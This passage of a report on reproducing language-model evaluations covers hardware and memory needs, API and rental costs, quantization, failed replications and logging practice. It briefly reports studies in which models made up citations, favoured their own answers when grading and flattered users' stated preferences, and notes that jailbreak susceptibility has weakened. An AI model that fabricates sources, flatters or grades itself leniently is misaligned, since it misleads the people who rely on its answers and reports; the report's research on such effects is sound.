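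| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 768 GB, H200 server | 384 GB, H100 server | 192 GB, H100 server |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 1,807 GB, B300 server | 904 GB, H200 server | 452 GB, H100 server |
| Tencent Hy4 | 774 billion | 1,858 GB, B300 server | 929 GB, H200 server | 464 GB, H100 server |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 2,400 GB, none | 1,200 GB, B300 server | 600 GB, H100 server |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T | 2.4 trillion | 5,760 GB, none | 2,880 GB, none | 1,440 GB, B300 server |
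| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | – | – | 1,680 GB, B300 server |

The dashes mark models whose developers published the weights at about 4 bits, so higher precision would take more memory without adding information. Kimi K3 needs slightly more memory than the table shows because its 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each small group of weights. Dell's catalog of models for its own servers lists only a B300 machine for Kimi K3.

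At 4 bits, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is slightly too large for the workstation card but would fit on a GB10, a small desktop system. The GB10 has 119 GB of memory, according to overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash isn't in the table because its stated size understates the memory it needs. DeepSeek describes it as a model with 552 billion parameters, most of them stored at 4 bits, which suggests about 276 GB. The download is 511 GB, mainly because it also includes lookup tables for short sequences of tokens. These hold another 196 billion parameters at 8 bits, which DeepSeek counts separately. With the 20% margin, the model needs 614 GB, only slightly less than an H100 server has, and the vLLM project suggests an H200 server instead. When planning a test, it is worth checking the size of the files as well as the parameter count.

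Low-precision formats have partly offset the growth in model size. In July 2024 the largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and took up 810 GB at 16 bits. vLLM (2024) recommended an 8-bit version for running it on one server. Kimi K3 has about seven times as many parameters, but its published weights take up less than twice the memory of the 16-bit Llama.

In May 2026 the blog Intelligibberish (2026) observed that the biggest recent gains in open-weight models had all come from models that need server hardware, while models for a single consumer graphics card with 16 to 24 GB of memory had improved only gradually.

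### What hardware academics have

Khandelwal and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed academic AI researchers in April 2024 about the computing power available to them for a project. The typical researcher could use four graphics processors for days at a time. The RTX 3090, which has 24 GB of memory and is made for desktops, was among the most popular cards. Four of them have 96 GB in total, the same as the workstation in the table. The survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and university Slack channels, so it may not represent the field well.

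An earlier survey of researchers in language processing, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), included people in industry and found that access to processors was very unequal. Fifteen participants (6.6%) had access to more than 100 processors each and together accounted for 85.6% of the total, while 87.8% of participants shared 9.7%.

*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, describes researchers who developed methods on about one 48 GB GPU each, then moved to a handful of shared servers with eight A100 GPUs each. Others studied very large models, starting with proprietary services such as GPT-4. To get reproducible results, they then repeated the work with open models, which required a cluster of many eight-GPU servers.

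The workshop participants also had trouble getting shared machines before conference deadlines, and some couldn't customize the software because they lacked administrator rights. Without those rights, it can be difficult to match the engine and driver versions of an earlier run.

This evidence is at least two years old, and universities have probably bought better hardware since. But a group would have had to upgrade from four desktop cards to an eight-card server to run even the smaller of the leading models. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, cites estimates of $250,000 to $320,000 for a server with eight H100s and $320,000 to $420,000 for one with eight H200s.

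### The cost of one evaluation

Renting a server avoids the purchase price, and paying a host for each token also removes the need to run one. To compare the costs of these two options, suppose an evaluation has 1,000 questions, with four answers to each. If each prompt has 500 tokens and each answer has 20,000, including the reasoning, the evaluation uses 2 million input tokens and 80 million output tokens.

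DeepSeek's own service charges $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for V4.1 Flash at off-peak times, according to Yotta Labs (2026). At those prices, the evaluation's 2 million input tokens and 80 million output tokens cost 2 × $0.15 + 80 × $0.60 = $48.30. Prices double at peak times.

vLLM's guide includes a setup for the same model on four H200s, with the lookup tables in the server's ordinary memory. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, gives a median rental price of $4.61 per H200 per hour in November 2026, so four cost $18.44. At that price, $48.30 pays for 2.6 hours. Renting is cheaper only if the server finishes the evaluation in that time, which means writing about 8,500 tokens per second.

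The number of questions hardly affects this threshold, because doubling it doubles both bills. If the input cost is small, the break-even speed is

tokens per second = hourly rent / (3,600 × price per output token).

The next table shows the same calculation for two more models. The Qwen price comes from *CloudGPU API Pricing*, which covers one host, and the Kimi price is Moonshot's own, as reported by SemiAnalysis.

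| Model | Cost per evaluation through the API | Rented machine | Break-even time | Break-even speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $48 | Four H200s, $18.44 an hour | 2.6 hours | 8,500 tokens per second |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | $97 | Four H200s, $18.44 an hour | 5.2 hours | 4,200 tokens per second |
| Qwen3.8 27B at CloudGPU | $217 | One H100, $3.92 an hour | 55 hours | 400 tokens per second |
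| Kimi K3 | $1,206 | Eight B300s, $74.56 an hour | 16 hours | 1,400 tokens per second |

For Qwen and Kimi, renting is probably cheaper at these prices, since a server that answers dozens of questions at once should exceed the required speeds. If a host charged less, the required speeds would rise in proportion. For DeepSeek, whether renting is cheaper depends on how well the evaluator tunes the server. The four H200s have room for about 20 million tokens of cache, or nearly 1,000 of these answers at once, so memory isn't the obstacle.

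These figures exclude setup. Eight hours of rented time to download the weights, fix the configuration and check the first answers would add about $148 for the DeepSeek machine, three times the API bill, and about $600 for Kimi K3, half its API bill. Someone checking a single published score has to pay all of this for one result, while a team planning ten evaluations can spread it across them.

Rental prices also vary widely. Sarı found H200s listed from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour, which would put DeepSeek's off-peak threshold between 3,800 and 25,000 tokens per second. Customers may typically pay less than the list price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a price of $2.74 for completed H100 rentals in mid-October and a median advertised price of $3.53, although the two samples covered different offers. Interruptible machines cost about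 46% less in Sarı's data. They suit benchmarks because a script that saves each answer loses only the unfinished ones when the machine stops.

The machines that the largest models need are also the hardest to find. Sarı could confirm availability for only 10% of B300 listings, against 30% for the H100 and 57% for the RTX 4090, a consumer card. Buying an H200 server makes sense only for heavy use, because its purchase price would pay for 12 to 16 months of nonstop rental at the median rate, before electricity and staff costs.

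Longer answers raise both bills. DeepSeek measured its published scores for V4.1 Flash at the highest reasoning effort, with an output limit of at least 256,000 tokens. If the answers averaged 100,000 tokens, the off-peak API bill would rise from $48 to about $240. According to vLLM's guide, which cites DeepSeek's technical report, effort levels of 60 to 80 out of 100 keep most of the accuracy with well under half the tokens.

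An evaluator who moves from the API to a rented server can change the test without noticing. DeepSeek's service converts "high" effort to the number 75, while the published software converts it to 50. vLLM recommends sending the number instead of the word. DeepSeek has also released two sets of weights, on 9 September and 17 October 2026. It reports that the later set raised the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a computer terminal, from 31.2 to 42.3. Anyone checking a September result therefore has to download the September weights.

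Evaluators can't always use the cheap API. When DeepSeek (2026) launched V4.1 Flash, it retired V4-Flash from its own service and temporarily sent requests for the old name to the new model. To repeat a test of V4-Flash, an evaluator has to find another host that offers it or rent a machine and load the weights.

### How quantization affects accuracy

Quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits, is the most common way to fit a model into less memory. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with 4-bit rounding from the fine-tuning stage onward, so the model learned to work with coarse weights, and its 4-bit version is the original. But when someone else rounds a finished 16-bit model to 4 bits, the result is a new model that may behave differently.

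Kurtic and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, measured how rounding the numbers in already trained Llama 3.1 models affects their scores on a broad set of academic and practical benchmarks. They compared three formats, which differ in the precision of the weights and of the activations, the intermediate numbers the model calculates.

| Format | Weights | Activations | Memory for 70B weights | Loss of accuracy |
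|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point | 8 bits | 8 bits | 70 GB | Essentially none |
| 8-bit integer | 8 bits | 8 bits | 70 GB | 1–3% per task on average |
| 4-bit integer | 4 bits | 16 bits | 35 GB | About the same as 8-bit integer |

The first two rows have the same number of bits but different results. Floating-point formats space their values more finely near zero, where most weights lie, while integer formats space them evenly. The rounding method also affects accuracy. Earlier studies reported losses of more than 10% for 8-bit integers, and Kurtic and colleagues attribute their better result to methods that adjust the scaling to the activations and correct for rounding errors in the weights. A label such as "8-bit" is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a copy has lost.

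A 1% to 3% loss from rounding the weights is easy to miss, because comparing two runs to within 2 points takes about 3,100 questions. Repeating the run and averaging the scores reduces random variation but not this loss, because every run uses the same rounded weights.

These results may not apply to every kind of test. The Llama 3.1 models don't write tens of thousands of reasoning tokens before answering, and rounding errors are more likely to cause a mistake in a longer answer. If rounding caused an average of one serious mistake per 100,000 tokens, a 300-token answer would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one, and a 30,000-token answer would have a 26% chance. Reasoning models often correct their own mistakes, so the real effect could be much smaller, but a benchmark with short answers can't measure it.

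Quantizing a model can change its refusal rate on a safety test even if its average score on ordinary benchmarks stays the same. Accuracy on science questions depends on what the model can work out, but a model can usually carry out the requests it refuses. If the probabilities of refusing and complying are close, a small change in the weights can alter the refusal rate without affecting accuracy on other questions. A quantized copy therefore needs to be compared with the original on the safety test itself.

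The results of Kurtic and colleagues don't apply below 4 bits. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores Kimi K3's experts at 2.5 bits per weight so that the model fits on one H200 server. At that precision, 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 875 GB. The method adapts the available values to each group of weights, which should help, but it also rounds weights that Moonshot trained specifically for 4 bits.

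Two quantized copies can share the same weight files and still behave differently. *DeepSeek V4 Flash W4A8 FP8* describes a version of DeepSeek V4-Flash that uses another group's 4-bit weights unchanged and edits only a configuration file, to lower the precision of the activations in the experts from 16 bits to 8. A hash of the weight files would be identical for both copies, so an evaluator should record the configuration file as well. This version is about 159 GB and fits on two H200s, so many more groups could run it than could run the leading models.

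### When a quantized score can stand for the original

If the developer published the weights in a low-precision format, scores from that format count as the model's scores, and the evaluator only has to name the format. Scores from any other quantized copy apply only to that copy, so a paper should name the copy, its number format and the method that produced it, not just the original model.

An evaluator can use a quantized copy's score to estimate the original model's score after comparing the two on the same questions. The comparison requires the full model for only a few hours, on rented hardware or at a host the evaluator has checked, since some hosts quantize models without saying so. Suppose that, out of 500 questions, the copy misses 24 that the original answers correctly and correctly answers 16 that the original misses. The copy scores 1.6 points lower. The standard error of this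 difference is about √40 / 500, or 1.3 points, so the 95% interval for the loss runs from −0.9 to 4.1 points. The evaluator can rule out a loss of 5 points, but not one of 3.

Whether a possible loss of 4 points matters depends on the claim. It doesn't change the ranking of two models that are 20 points apart, but if they are 2 points apart, an evaluator can't tell from the quantized copy which is better. The comparison between the copy and the original also applies only to the type of task tested, so a match on short science questions doesn't justify reporting the copy's score on long coding tasks as the original's.

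Testing a copy with weights rounded to 4 bits can still give some evidence about the original model's dangerous abilities. If the copy can complete a cyberattack exercise, the original very probably can too, because rounding weights rarely gives a model new skills. If the copy fails, the evidence is much weaker, since the original might have succeeded. This reasoning doesn't apply to refusal rates, which rounding could raise or lower.

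### Moving weights to ordinary memory

Offloading keeps part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper and larger than VRAM but slower for the graphics processor to reach. Unlike quantization, it doesn't change the weights, an important advantage for anyone repeating a test. According to vLLM's guide, moving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's lookup tables to ordinary memory leaves the output unchanged.

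The speed of a model with offloading depends on which part is offloaded. Lookup tables suit offloading well because the model reads only a few rows for each token, and offloading them lets four H200s run the model instead of eight. The experts are harder to offload because the model reads billions of their weights for every token.

vLLM's guide includes measurements from a DGX Station, a desktop machine with one GB300 processor, 252 GB of fast memory and 496 GB of ordinary memory. The setup kept the lookup tables and 60 GiB of experts in ordinary memory. The machine wrote 90.5 tokens per second when it worked on one answer and about 420 in total when it worked on 16. At that rate, the 80 million tokens of the example evaluation would take 53 hours. If the machine cost as much to rent as a B300, at a median of $9.32 an hour, the run would cost about $490, ten times the off-peak API price.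 A group that already owned the machine could simply leave it running for a weekend.

An ordinary desktop computer would be far slower. V4.1 Flash uses 16 billion parameters for each output token, or about 8.5 GB at just over 4 bits per parameter. If the computer had enough memory to hold the whole model and could read from that memory at 80 GB per second, a typical desktop speed, it would generate at most nine or ten tokens per second. The evaluation would take more than three months if the computer worked on one answer at a time. Offloading on such a machine is useful for checking a few disputed answers, but not for running a benchmark.

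### Smaller models as stand-ins

An evaluator who can't run a large model may test a smaller one from the same family and assume that the results apply to both. DeepSeek's own scores for two models of the same generation, V4-Flash (284 billion parameters) and V4-Pro (1.6 trillion), indicate how risky this is. The figures come from a copy of DeepSeek's model card in AMAImedia's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-FP8-GGUF*.

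| Test | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 89.9 | 92.4 |
| CyberGym (security) | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software tasks) | 54.4 | 62.7 |
| SEC-Bench Pro (security) | 30.9 | 56.4 |
| ExploitGym (security) | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (factual recall, before post-training) | 30.1 | 55.2 |

On GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question test, the gap between V4-Flash and V4-Pro is about as large as chance could produce. On SEC-Bench Pro, V4-Pro scores nearly twice as high as V4-Flash. Using V4-Flash to estimate the risk of V4-Pro would have given a roughly correct result on CyberGym and a badly wrong one on SEC-Bench Pro, although both are security tests. A close match on one benchmark therefore doesn't justify substituting the smaller model for the larger one on another.

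An evaluator also cannot correct for the difference using model size. V4.1 Flash has about a third as many parameters as V4-Pro, not counting its lookup tables, but scores 62.8 on SEC-Bench Pro. New training methods and data can matter more than the number of parameters, so a trend seen in one generation of models may not hold in the next.

Small models are still useful for questions about a method, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiments on rounding. A researcher can try a new prompt or scoring rule on models of several sizes and report the range of sizes in which it works.

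A small model is also a cheap way to find mistakes in the test itself, such as a wrong chat template, an output limit that is too low or a scoring rule that misses correct answers. These mistakes will often show up on any model. An RTX 4090 rents for $0.48 an hour, compared with $74.56 for the server needed to run Kimi K3, so it makes sense to fix the script on the smaller machine first.

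## Attempts to repeat published studies

When a group of software engineering researchers tried to repeat published studies in 2025, missing files and broken code stopped them more often than retired models or a lack of hardware did.

### From 85 papers to five

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) started with 85 papers from two 2024 conferences that reported experiments with language models. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete, working code and data, and only five of the 18 could be run.

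The researchers ran each of the five studies up to 30 times, or until the API fees reached $500. They estimated the range that held 95% of their own results and counted an original value as reproduced if it fell within that range. Some reruns covered only part of the original experiments.

| Task | Snapshot in the rerun | Runs | Original values inside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating code | gpt-4-0613 | 15 | 0 of 2 |
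| Summarizing code | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 30 | None |
| Writing regular expressions (text search patterns) | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 30 | 5 of 26 |
| Finding security flaws in code | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 30 | About two-thirds |
| Parsing computer logs | The one the original specified | 30 | 25 of 32 |

Angermeir and colleagues concluded that two of the five studies reproduced in part and the other three did not reproduce. The five reruns cost about $590 in total.

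This rule makes it easier for unstable results to count as reproduced. In the security study, the original precision (the share of flagged code that really had a flaw) was 75.2% for one prompt. The reruns had a median of 70.4%, but 95% of them fell between 53.1% and 81.5%, so the original value passed. In the log study, one original score of 0.968 failed because the reruns fell between 0.971 and 0.990, even though it was much closer to its reruns. A pass in the security study is therefore weak evidence that the original number was right.

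The largest gap was in code translation. The original study reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of programs from Python correctly, compared with 45.6% to 55.3% in the reruns. The original didn't name a snapshot, so Angermeir and colleagues picked the June 2023 version. Chen and colleagues had found that this version added formatting marks to working code, which caused an automatic judge to reject it. If the translation study's scripts didn't remove such marks, they could explain much of the drop. Another possible cause is the rebuilt software for compiling and running the translated programs.

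In the study of code summaries, the conclusion changed along with the scores. The original paper proposed adding three kinds of information about the code to the prompt, and reported that this improved the summaries. In the reruns, the method still helped slightly for Java but made the summaries worse for Python and PHP. The regular-expression study kept its general trends, such as better results with ten attempts than with one. But that trend would hold for almost any model, because extra attempts can only raise the chance that at least one is right.

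In four of the five reruns, Angermeir and colleagues chose the snapshot themselves. The regular-expression paper named the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its code did not, and the rerun used a later version. The failures are therefore not evidence that a fixed snapshot gives different results over time, and Angermeir and colleagues say they could not test OpenAI's promise that it doesn't.

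### Broken code and retired models

Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data, and another 15 provided too little to reconstruct the experiment. Hosting did not cause any of these 50 failures. The 18 more promising papers had various problems, and many had more than one.

| Problem | Papers affected, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Missing files | 6 |
| Missing or conflicting library versions | 6 |
| Errors in the code | 5 |
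| Retired models | 5 |
| Incomplete instructions | 4 |
| Code that would not run at all | 2 |
| No handling of errors during long runs | 2 |
| Withdrawn outside service | 1 |

Angermeir and colleagues could still partly run two of the five papers with retired models. The other three each had at least one other problem. Of the 13 papers that could not be run, ten had no retired model listed among their problems, so permanent access to every OpenAI model would not have been enough to repeat those ten.

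The table may understate how often retired models prevent replication, because a script that crashes on a missing file never calls the model. Angermeir and colleagues found old library versions that worked and rebuilt missing evaluation code from the documentation. But they couldn't repeat the experiments that had used code-davinci-002 or text-davinci-003, because only OpenAI could make those models available again.

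The researchers did not ask the original authors for help because they wanted to keep the reruns independent. The original authors might have supplied missing scripts, so the count of five measures only what readers can do with the published material. The sample also has no comparison group of studies that used downloaded models, so readers cannot tell from these figures whether commercial models make a study harder to repeat. Half of the papers with the Association for Computing Machinery's badge for reusable code and data no longer met its requirements after about a year.

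When the code is in good order, model retirement causes more of the failures. Wheeler (2026), in *LLMs for Mortals 6 months later*, describes rebuilding his programming book about six months after its release, using the same library versions. The book contains 264 pieces of Python code that call models from several companies. Most of the code still ran, but he had to replace three models that had been retired. One was Claude 3 Haiku, which he had used to show readers how to test an older, cheaper model against Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic no longer had a cheaper model than Haiku 4.5, so he compared it with the more expensive Sonnet 4.5 instead. The new example still teaches readers to check whether a cheaper model is good enough, but the original comparison can no longer be run. Wheeler was checking that his examples worked, which is easier than getting the same scores.

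### Codex and text-davinci-003

Most of the code-summary study had used code-davinci-002, part of Codex, OpenAI's family of models for writing code. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, far less than it now promises for generally available models. Researchers protested because published work depended on Codex, and OpenAI responded that they could keep using the models through its research access program.

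Such a program can allow a project already under way to continue. It is less useful for checking published results, since each new reader has to apply and the company can still end access later. When Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat the code-summary study, they could no longer use code-davinci-002 and had to leave out most of the study's experiments, including those that measured the effect of each added kind of information separately.

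Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich were similarly unable to repeat their own published study after OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, by Dipankar Sarkar, summarizes their 2024 comment about this in Nature Communications. Other researchers could still inspect the data and code, but nobody outside OpenAI could generate new answers from the model. Its retirement was clearly the obstacle, because Johnson and Obradovich had designed the study and still had the prompts. This single case does not show how often the problem occurs.

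### Open weights behind a closed endpoint

Publishing a model's weights doesn't prevent a host from withdrawing it. Sarkar's own study used open-weight models at one commercial host and ranked eight model variants by how consistently they inferred the structure of a prompt. He took the measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. When he checked the endpoints again on 17 August, the host had retired four of the eight ranked models. The study names 15 models in all, including some that he had only tried out or that had given too few usable results to rank. The host had retired ten of the 15, in two batches on 16 June and 15 July.

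The host returned an error that gave the retirement date, so a rerun could at least not mistake another model's answers for those of a retired one. But the retirements left several questions open:

- The top two models, MiniMax M2.1 and Gemma 3 12B, were too close to rank reliably, partly because MiniMax M2.1 had completed only three prompts. More prompts might have settled the order, but the host had retired both.
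- DeepSeek V3.1 had returned no usable answer in 27 logged attempts, and an earlier version of the study called DeepSeek's models structurally inaccessible. Sarkar later suspected his own software, which gave up after 60 seconds. He withdrew the claim but could not confirm the cause, because that model was gone too.
- He ran a second experiment with prompts that had no marked structure, using 11 models the host still offered. Only four of them had also been in the first ranking, too few to tell whether the order stayed the same.

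Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs. Many of the prompts contained explicitly marked rules, so he could still compare those outputs with the correct lists without sending new requests. On average, the models had returned 86% of the marked rules. The more consistent model was not always the more accurate one. Mistral Large 3 ranked above the much smaller Ministral 3 8B for consistency but found fewer of the rules. If he had kept only the scores, he could not have checked this after the host withdrew Ministral.

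Researchers can use saved outputs to reanalyze old answers, for example by applying a different scoring rule or checking the original one for mistakes. Saved outputs can't show how the model would have responded to another prompt, a higher output limit or a longer timeout.

Open weights can help with those questions if the files are still available for download. By the rule of thumb in vLLM's guide, Gemma 3 12B needs about 29 GB at 16 bits, which fits on a 32 GB consumer card. DeepSeek V3.1 needs about 805 GB even at 8 bits, which takes a server with eight H200s. Because of the host's decision, repeating half of the ranking now requires finding hardware, which is cheap for some models and expensive for others, when before it required only a few requests.

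A local run would still be a new measurement with a different serving stack. Sarkar notes that he queried the models by name and could not verify which weights had answered. A local copy's answers to the same prompts could also be compared with the saved ones to help check this, but the comparison would be weak because he had only two to five answers per prompt. The study covers one host and one unusual task, so it can't show how often hosts withdraw open-weight models.

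### How many papers depend on old models

Two studies have estimated how much published work is affected by this problem. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) looked at 1,845 publications that compared language models, 88% of them journal articles. The median model was 474 days old, or almost 16 months, when the work appeared online. Many of the proprietary models retired in 2026 had been available for about that long.

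In 2024, the median age was 504 days for journal articles and 226 days for preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Peer review may not explain the whole gap, because there were only 42 preprints that year and they may have covered different topics.

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) compared publication dates with model retirement dates. Of 8,931 mentions of models in biomedical papers, 41.6% involved a model with a retirement date within two years of publication. In 256 cases, the model was already retired when the paper appeared. The 83 papers that used Gemini 2.5 Pro came out an average of 322 days before the model's scheduled retirement.

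These figures measure the papers' exposure to model retirement. Nobody tried to rerun the studies, and Angermeir and colleagues' results suggest that many attempts would have failed even if the models had still been available.

### Old findings on newer models

Readers often care more about whether a finding applies to the models people use now than about the original model. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) tested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026.

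For each finding, they ran the original setup on the newer models and fitted a trend line for the effect against release date. They then compared the line's value in September 2026 with the original effect. A relative effect of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means it has disappeared. They classified a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

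One of the findings came from a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, who asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. If the effect is measured as the share of fake citations, the finding expires when the trend line reaches 11%. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely made up citations, though some other current models still did. Because the classification is based on the trend line, a finding can expire while the effect remains strong in individual models.

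Of the 50 findings, 22 (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, 8 (16%) had persisted and 3 (6%) had strengthened. Many of the expired findings were failures at particular tasks, such as counting letters, doing arithmetic in other bases or finding a fact in the middle of a long text. Susceptibility to jailbreaks had weakened. The three findings that had strengthened were models' preference for their own answers when grading, praise that follows the user's preference, and uneven choices when asked for random numbers.

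The expired findings took about 16 months on average to fade, according to Gubailovsky (2026) in the Russian magazine TechInsider. A tendency to reason too long about simple arithmetic had faded after about six weeks, while a stereotyped description of Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

The percentages apply to famous findings, which are not a random sample of research. Even for a random sample of 50, the 95% interval around 44% would run from about 30% to 58%. Famous findings could also stop holding true sooner, since developers can train a model on a well-known failure. A model that now counts the letters in "strawberry" correctly may have learned that example without getting much better at counting letters in general, and repeating the original test can't rule this out.

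### Wrong findings and outdated ones

If a finding fails on a new model, the original result may still be correct. Results from a 2026 model can contradict a general claim such as "Language models make up citations", but not "ChatGPT made up 55% of its citations in this 2023 test", which describes one system at one time.

Published papers often go from reporting results for a specific model to drawing conclusions about AI in general. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) cites an April 2026 paper that concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. All of its AI answers came from GPT-4o, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. If a newer model beat the students, the general conclusion would be out of date, but the paper's scores could still be accurate.

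To find out whether the original result was correct, someone would have to run the original model again. The combination of the two tests is more informative than either alone:

| Original model, tested again | Newer model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect appears | Effect appears | The finding was correct and still applies |
| Effect appears | No effect | The finding was correct but newer models differ |
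| No effect | No effect | The original result was wrong, or the endpoint or test setup has changed |
| Model retired | No effect | The finding is out of date, or was never correct |

Queen and Zou included reproduction checks, but nobody outside a company can rerun a proprietary model once the company stops serving it. The oldest of their 20 models came out in July 2024, so none could have been the GPT-3.5 that Walters and Wilder tested. The average expired finding lasted about as long as many proprietary models stay available, so by the time researchers notice that an effect has faded, the model needed to check the original claim may be unavailable.

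It is hard to say how much of the 44% reflects real change, because researchers are more likely to publish and cite striking results, and some of those are partly due to chance. Those results would probably shrink in a second test even on the same model. Real improvement is the more plausible explanation for fabricated citations, since 55% is a large effect and the newest models rarely show it. Chance could explain much more of the decline in a small bias that was measured once with a few dozen prompts.

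In the dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers, Narayanan and Kapoor could test the March 2023 snapshot on composite numbers because OpenAI was still serving it. If it had already been retired, they could still have pointed out the flaw in the original test, but they could not have shown how that version responded to composite numbers.

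## What evaluators can record, and the case for and against closed models

An evaluator can record exactly what the test measured and repeat part of it while the model is still running. This takes little time or money, and most of it can't be done after the company retires the model.

### Before the run

The evaluator needs a name for a fixed version, if the provider offers one, and an idea of how long that version will last. For OpenAI models, a script can look up the end date. According to OpenAI's *Retrieve model*, the request returns a shutdown_date field, which is null if the company hasn't announced a date. OpenAI can still retire a preview model with two weeks' notice, so it's worth repeating the lookup every week until the study is out.

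The lookup is safer than waiting for an email. OpenAI emails customers who are actively using a model, and Anthropic emails customers with active deployments on its own API. A team that finished its runs in spring and is waiting for peer review in autumn may not get an email from either company.

Evaluators should also save dated copies of the provider's changelog, deprecation page and model page, because providers edit them. Anthropic's entry for 4 September 2024, on the retirement of Claude 1, recommends Claude Haiku 4.5 as the replacement. That model's snapshot name is dated October 2025, so Anthropic must have rewritten the entry at least a year later. The edit helps customers, but readers who want to know what a provider promised on the day of a test need that day's version of the page.

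Default settings can change from one model to the next. OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Sol uses medium reasoning effort unless a request sets another level. A developer in the forum thread *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* complained that the default effort kept changing within the GPT-5 family, and asked OpenAI to list the default and the accepted levels for every model. Setting the effort in each request avoids the problem.

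### During the run

The log should contain both the model name in the request and the one in the response. OpenAI routes requests for gpt-5.6 to gpt-5.6-sol, so a log with only the requested name may omit the more specific one. The log should also include the host and, where customers can choose one, the region. A gateway such as OpenRouter can send consecutive requests to different hosts, so the log has to include the host for every request.

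Evaluators can easily lose track of settings that a model rejects. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer who asked gpt-5-nano for a temperature of 0.1 got the error "Only the default (1) value is supported". Many scripts catch errors and try again. If a script retries without the temperature setting, the run will finish normally at temperature 1 while the configuration file still lists 0.1. The log should therefore include the error text, the request that finally succeeded, and the API version. The version matters because Anthropic's newest one rejects settings that older versions accept for some models.

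Some endpoints return a fingerprint of the backend, which Microsoft recommends for monitoring changes. The fingerprint can help evaluators date a change. If it changes during a run, they can compare the scores before and after, provided that the script asked the questions in random order. But *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) notes that the fingerprint changes often and that nobody can go back to an earlier one.

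The script should save each raw response in full, with its time, token counts and reason for stopping.

### Two sample records

The table shows example records for two runs. The proprietary run uses GPT-6 Astra. The open-weight run extends an example from Baltes and colleagues, in which Ollama, a program for downloading and running models, loads an 8-bit copy of Llama 3.3 70B. The times, scores and request counts are invented.

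| Item | Proprietary run | Open-weight run |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested | gpt-6-astra | llama3.3:70b-instruct-q8_0 |
| Model identified | gpt-6-astra in every response | Checksum d5b5e1b84868 |
| Shutdown date | None announced by 4 December 2026 | Not applicable; weights saved |
| Host or hardware | OpenAI's API, no region chosen | One RTX PRO 6000 card, 96 GB |
| Serving software | Unknown | Ollama, in a saved container |
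| Precision | Unknown | 8 bits (q8_0) |
| System prompt | None sent; hidden text unknown | None; chat template saved |
| Reasoning effort | High | Not applicable |
| Temperature and top-p | Rejected in a trial request; error saved | 0.7 and 0.8 |
| Seed | Not sent | 23487 |
| Output limit | 64,000 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Time (UTC) | 4 December 2026, 09:10–15:40 | 5 December 2026, 08:00–21:30 |
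| Requests | 2,000 answered; 14 timeouts, all repeated | 2,000 answered; no failures |
| Control questions, before and after | 81.4% and 80.8% | 72.6% and 73.0% |
| Saved files | Responses, prompts, scripts, provider's pages | Responses, prompts, scripts, weights |

Anyone with a suitable graphics card can load the same Llama file and compare its checksum. Evaluators of GPT-6 Astra have to rely mainly on the date of their run to identify the model, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a default snapshot with no date in its name. Baltes and colleagues tell researchers who use commercial models to report what they can find out and acknowledge the rest as a limitation.

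They require published papers to report at least the exact model version, the settings the researchers chose and the date of the run. They also require researchers to publish all prompts unless confidentiality prevents it, and recommend reporting defaults, checksums and the quantization method.

Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues reached a similar list by vote in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. A panel of 68 experts rated a first draft, and 80 voted on the revised items. An item needed more than two-thirds support to pass. Fourteen passed, including the exact model version, the prompts and the code. Conversation transcripts and comparisons with other models did not get enough votes and became optional. Transcripts from human participants can contain personal data, which may explain some of the votes against requiring them. Evaluators rarely have a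 good reason to leave out a hosted model's benchmark answers.

### After the run

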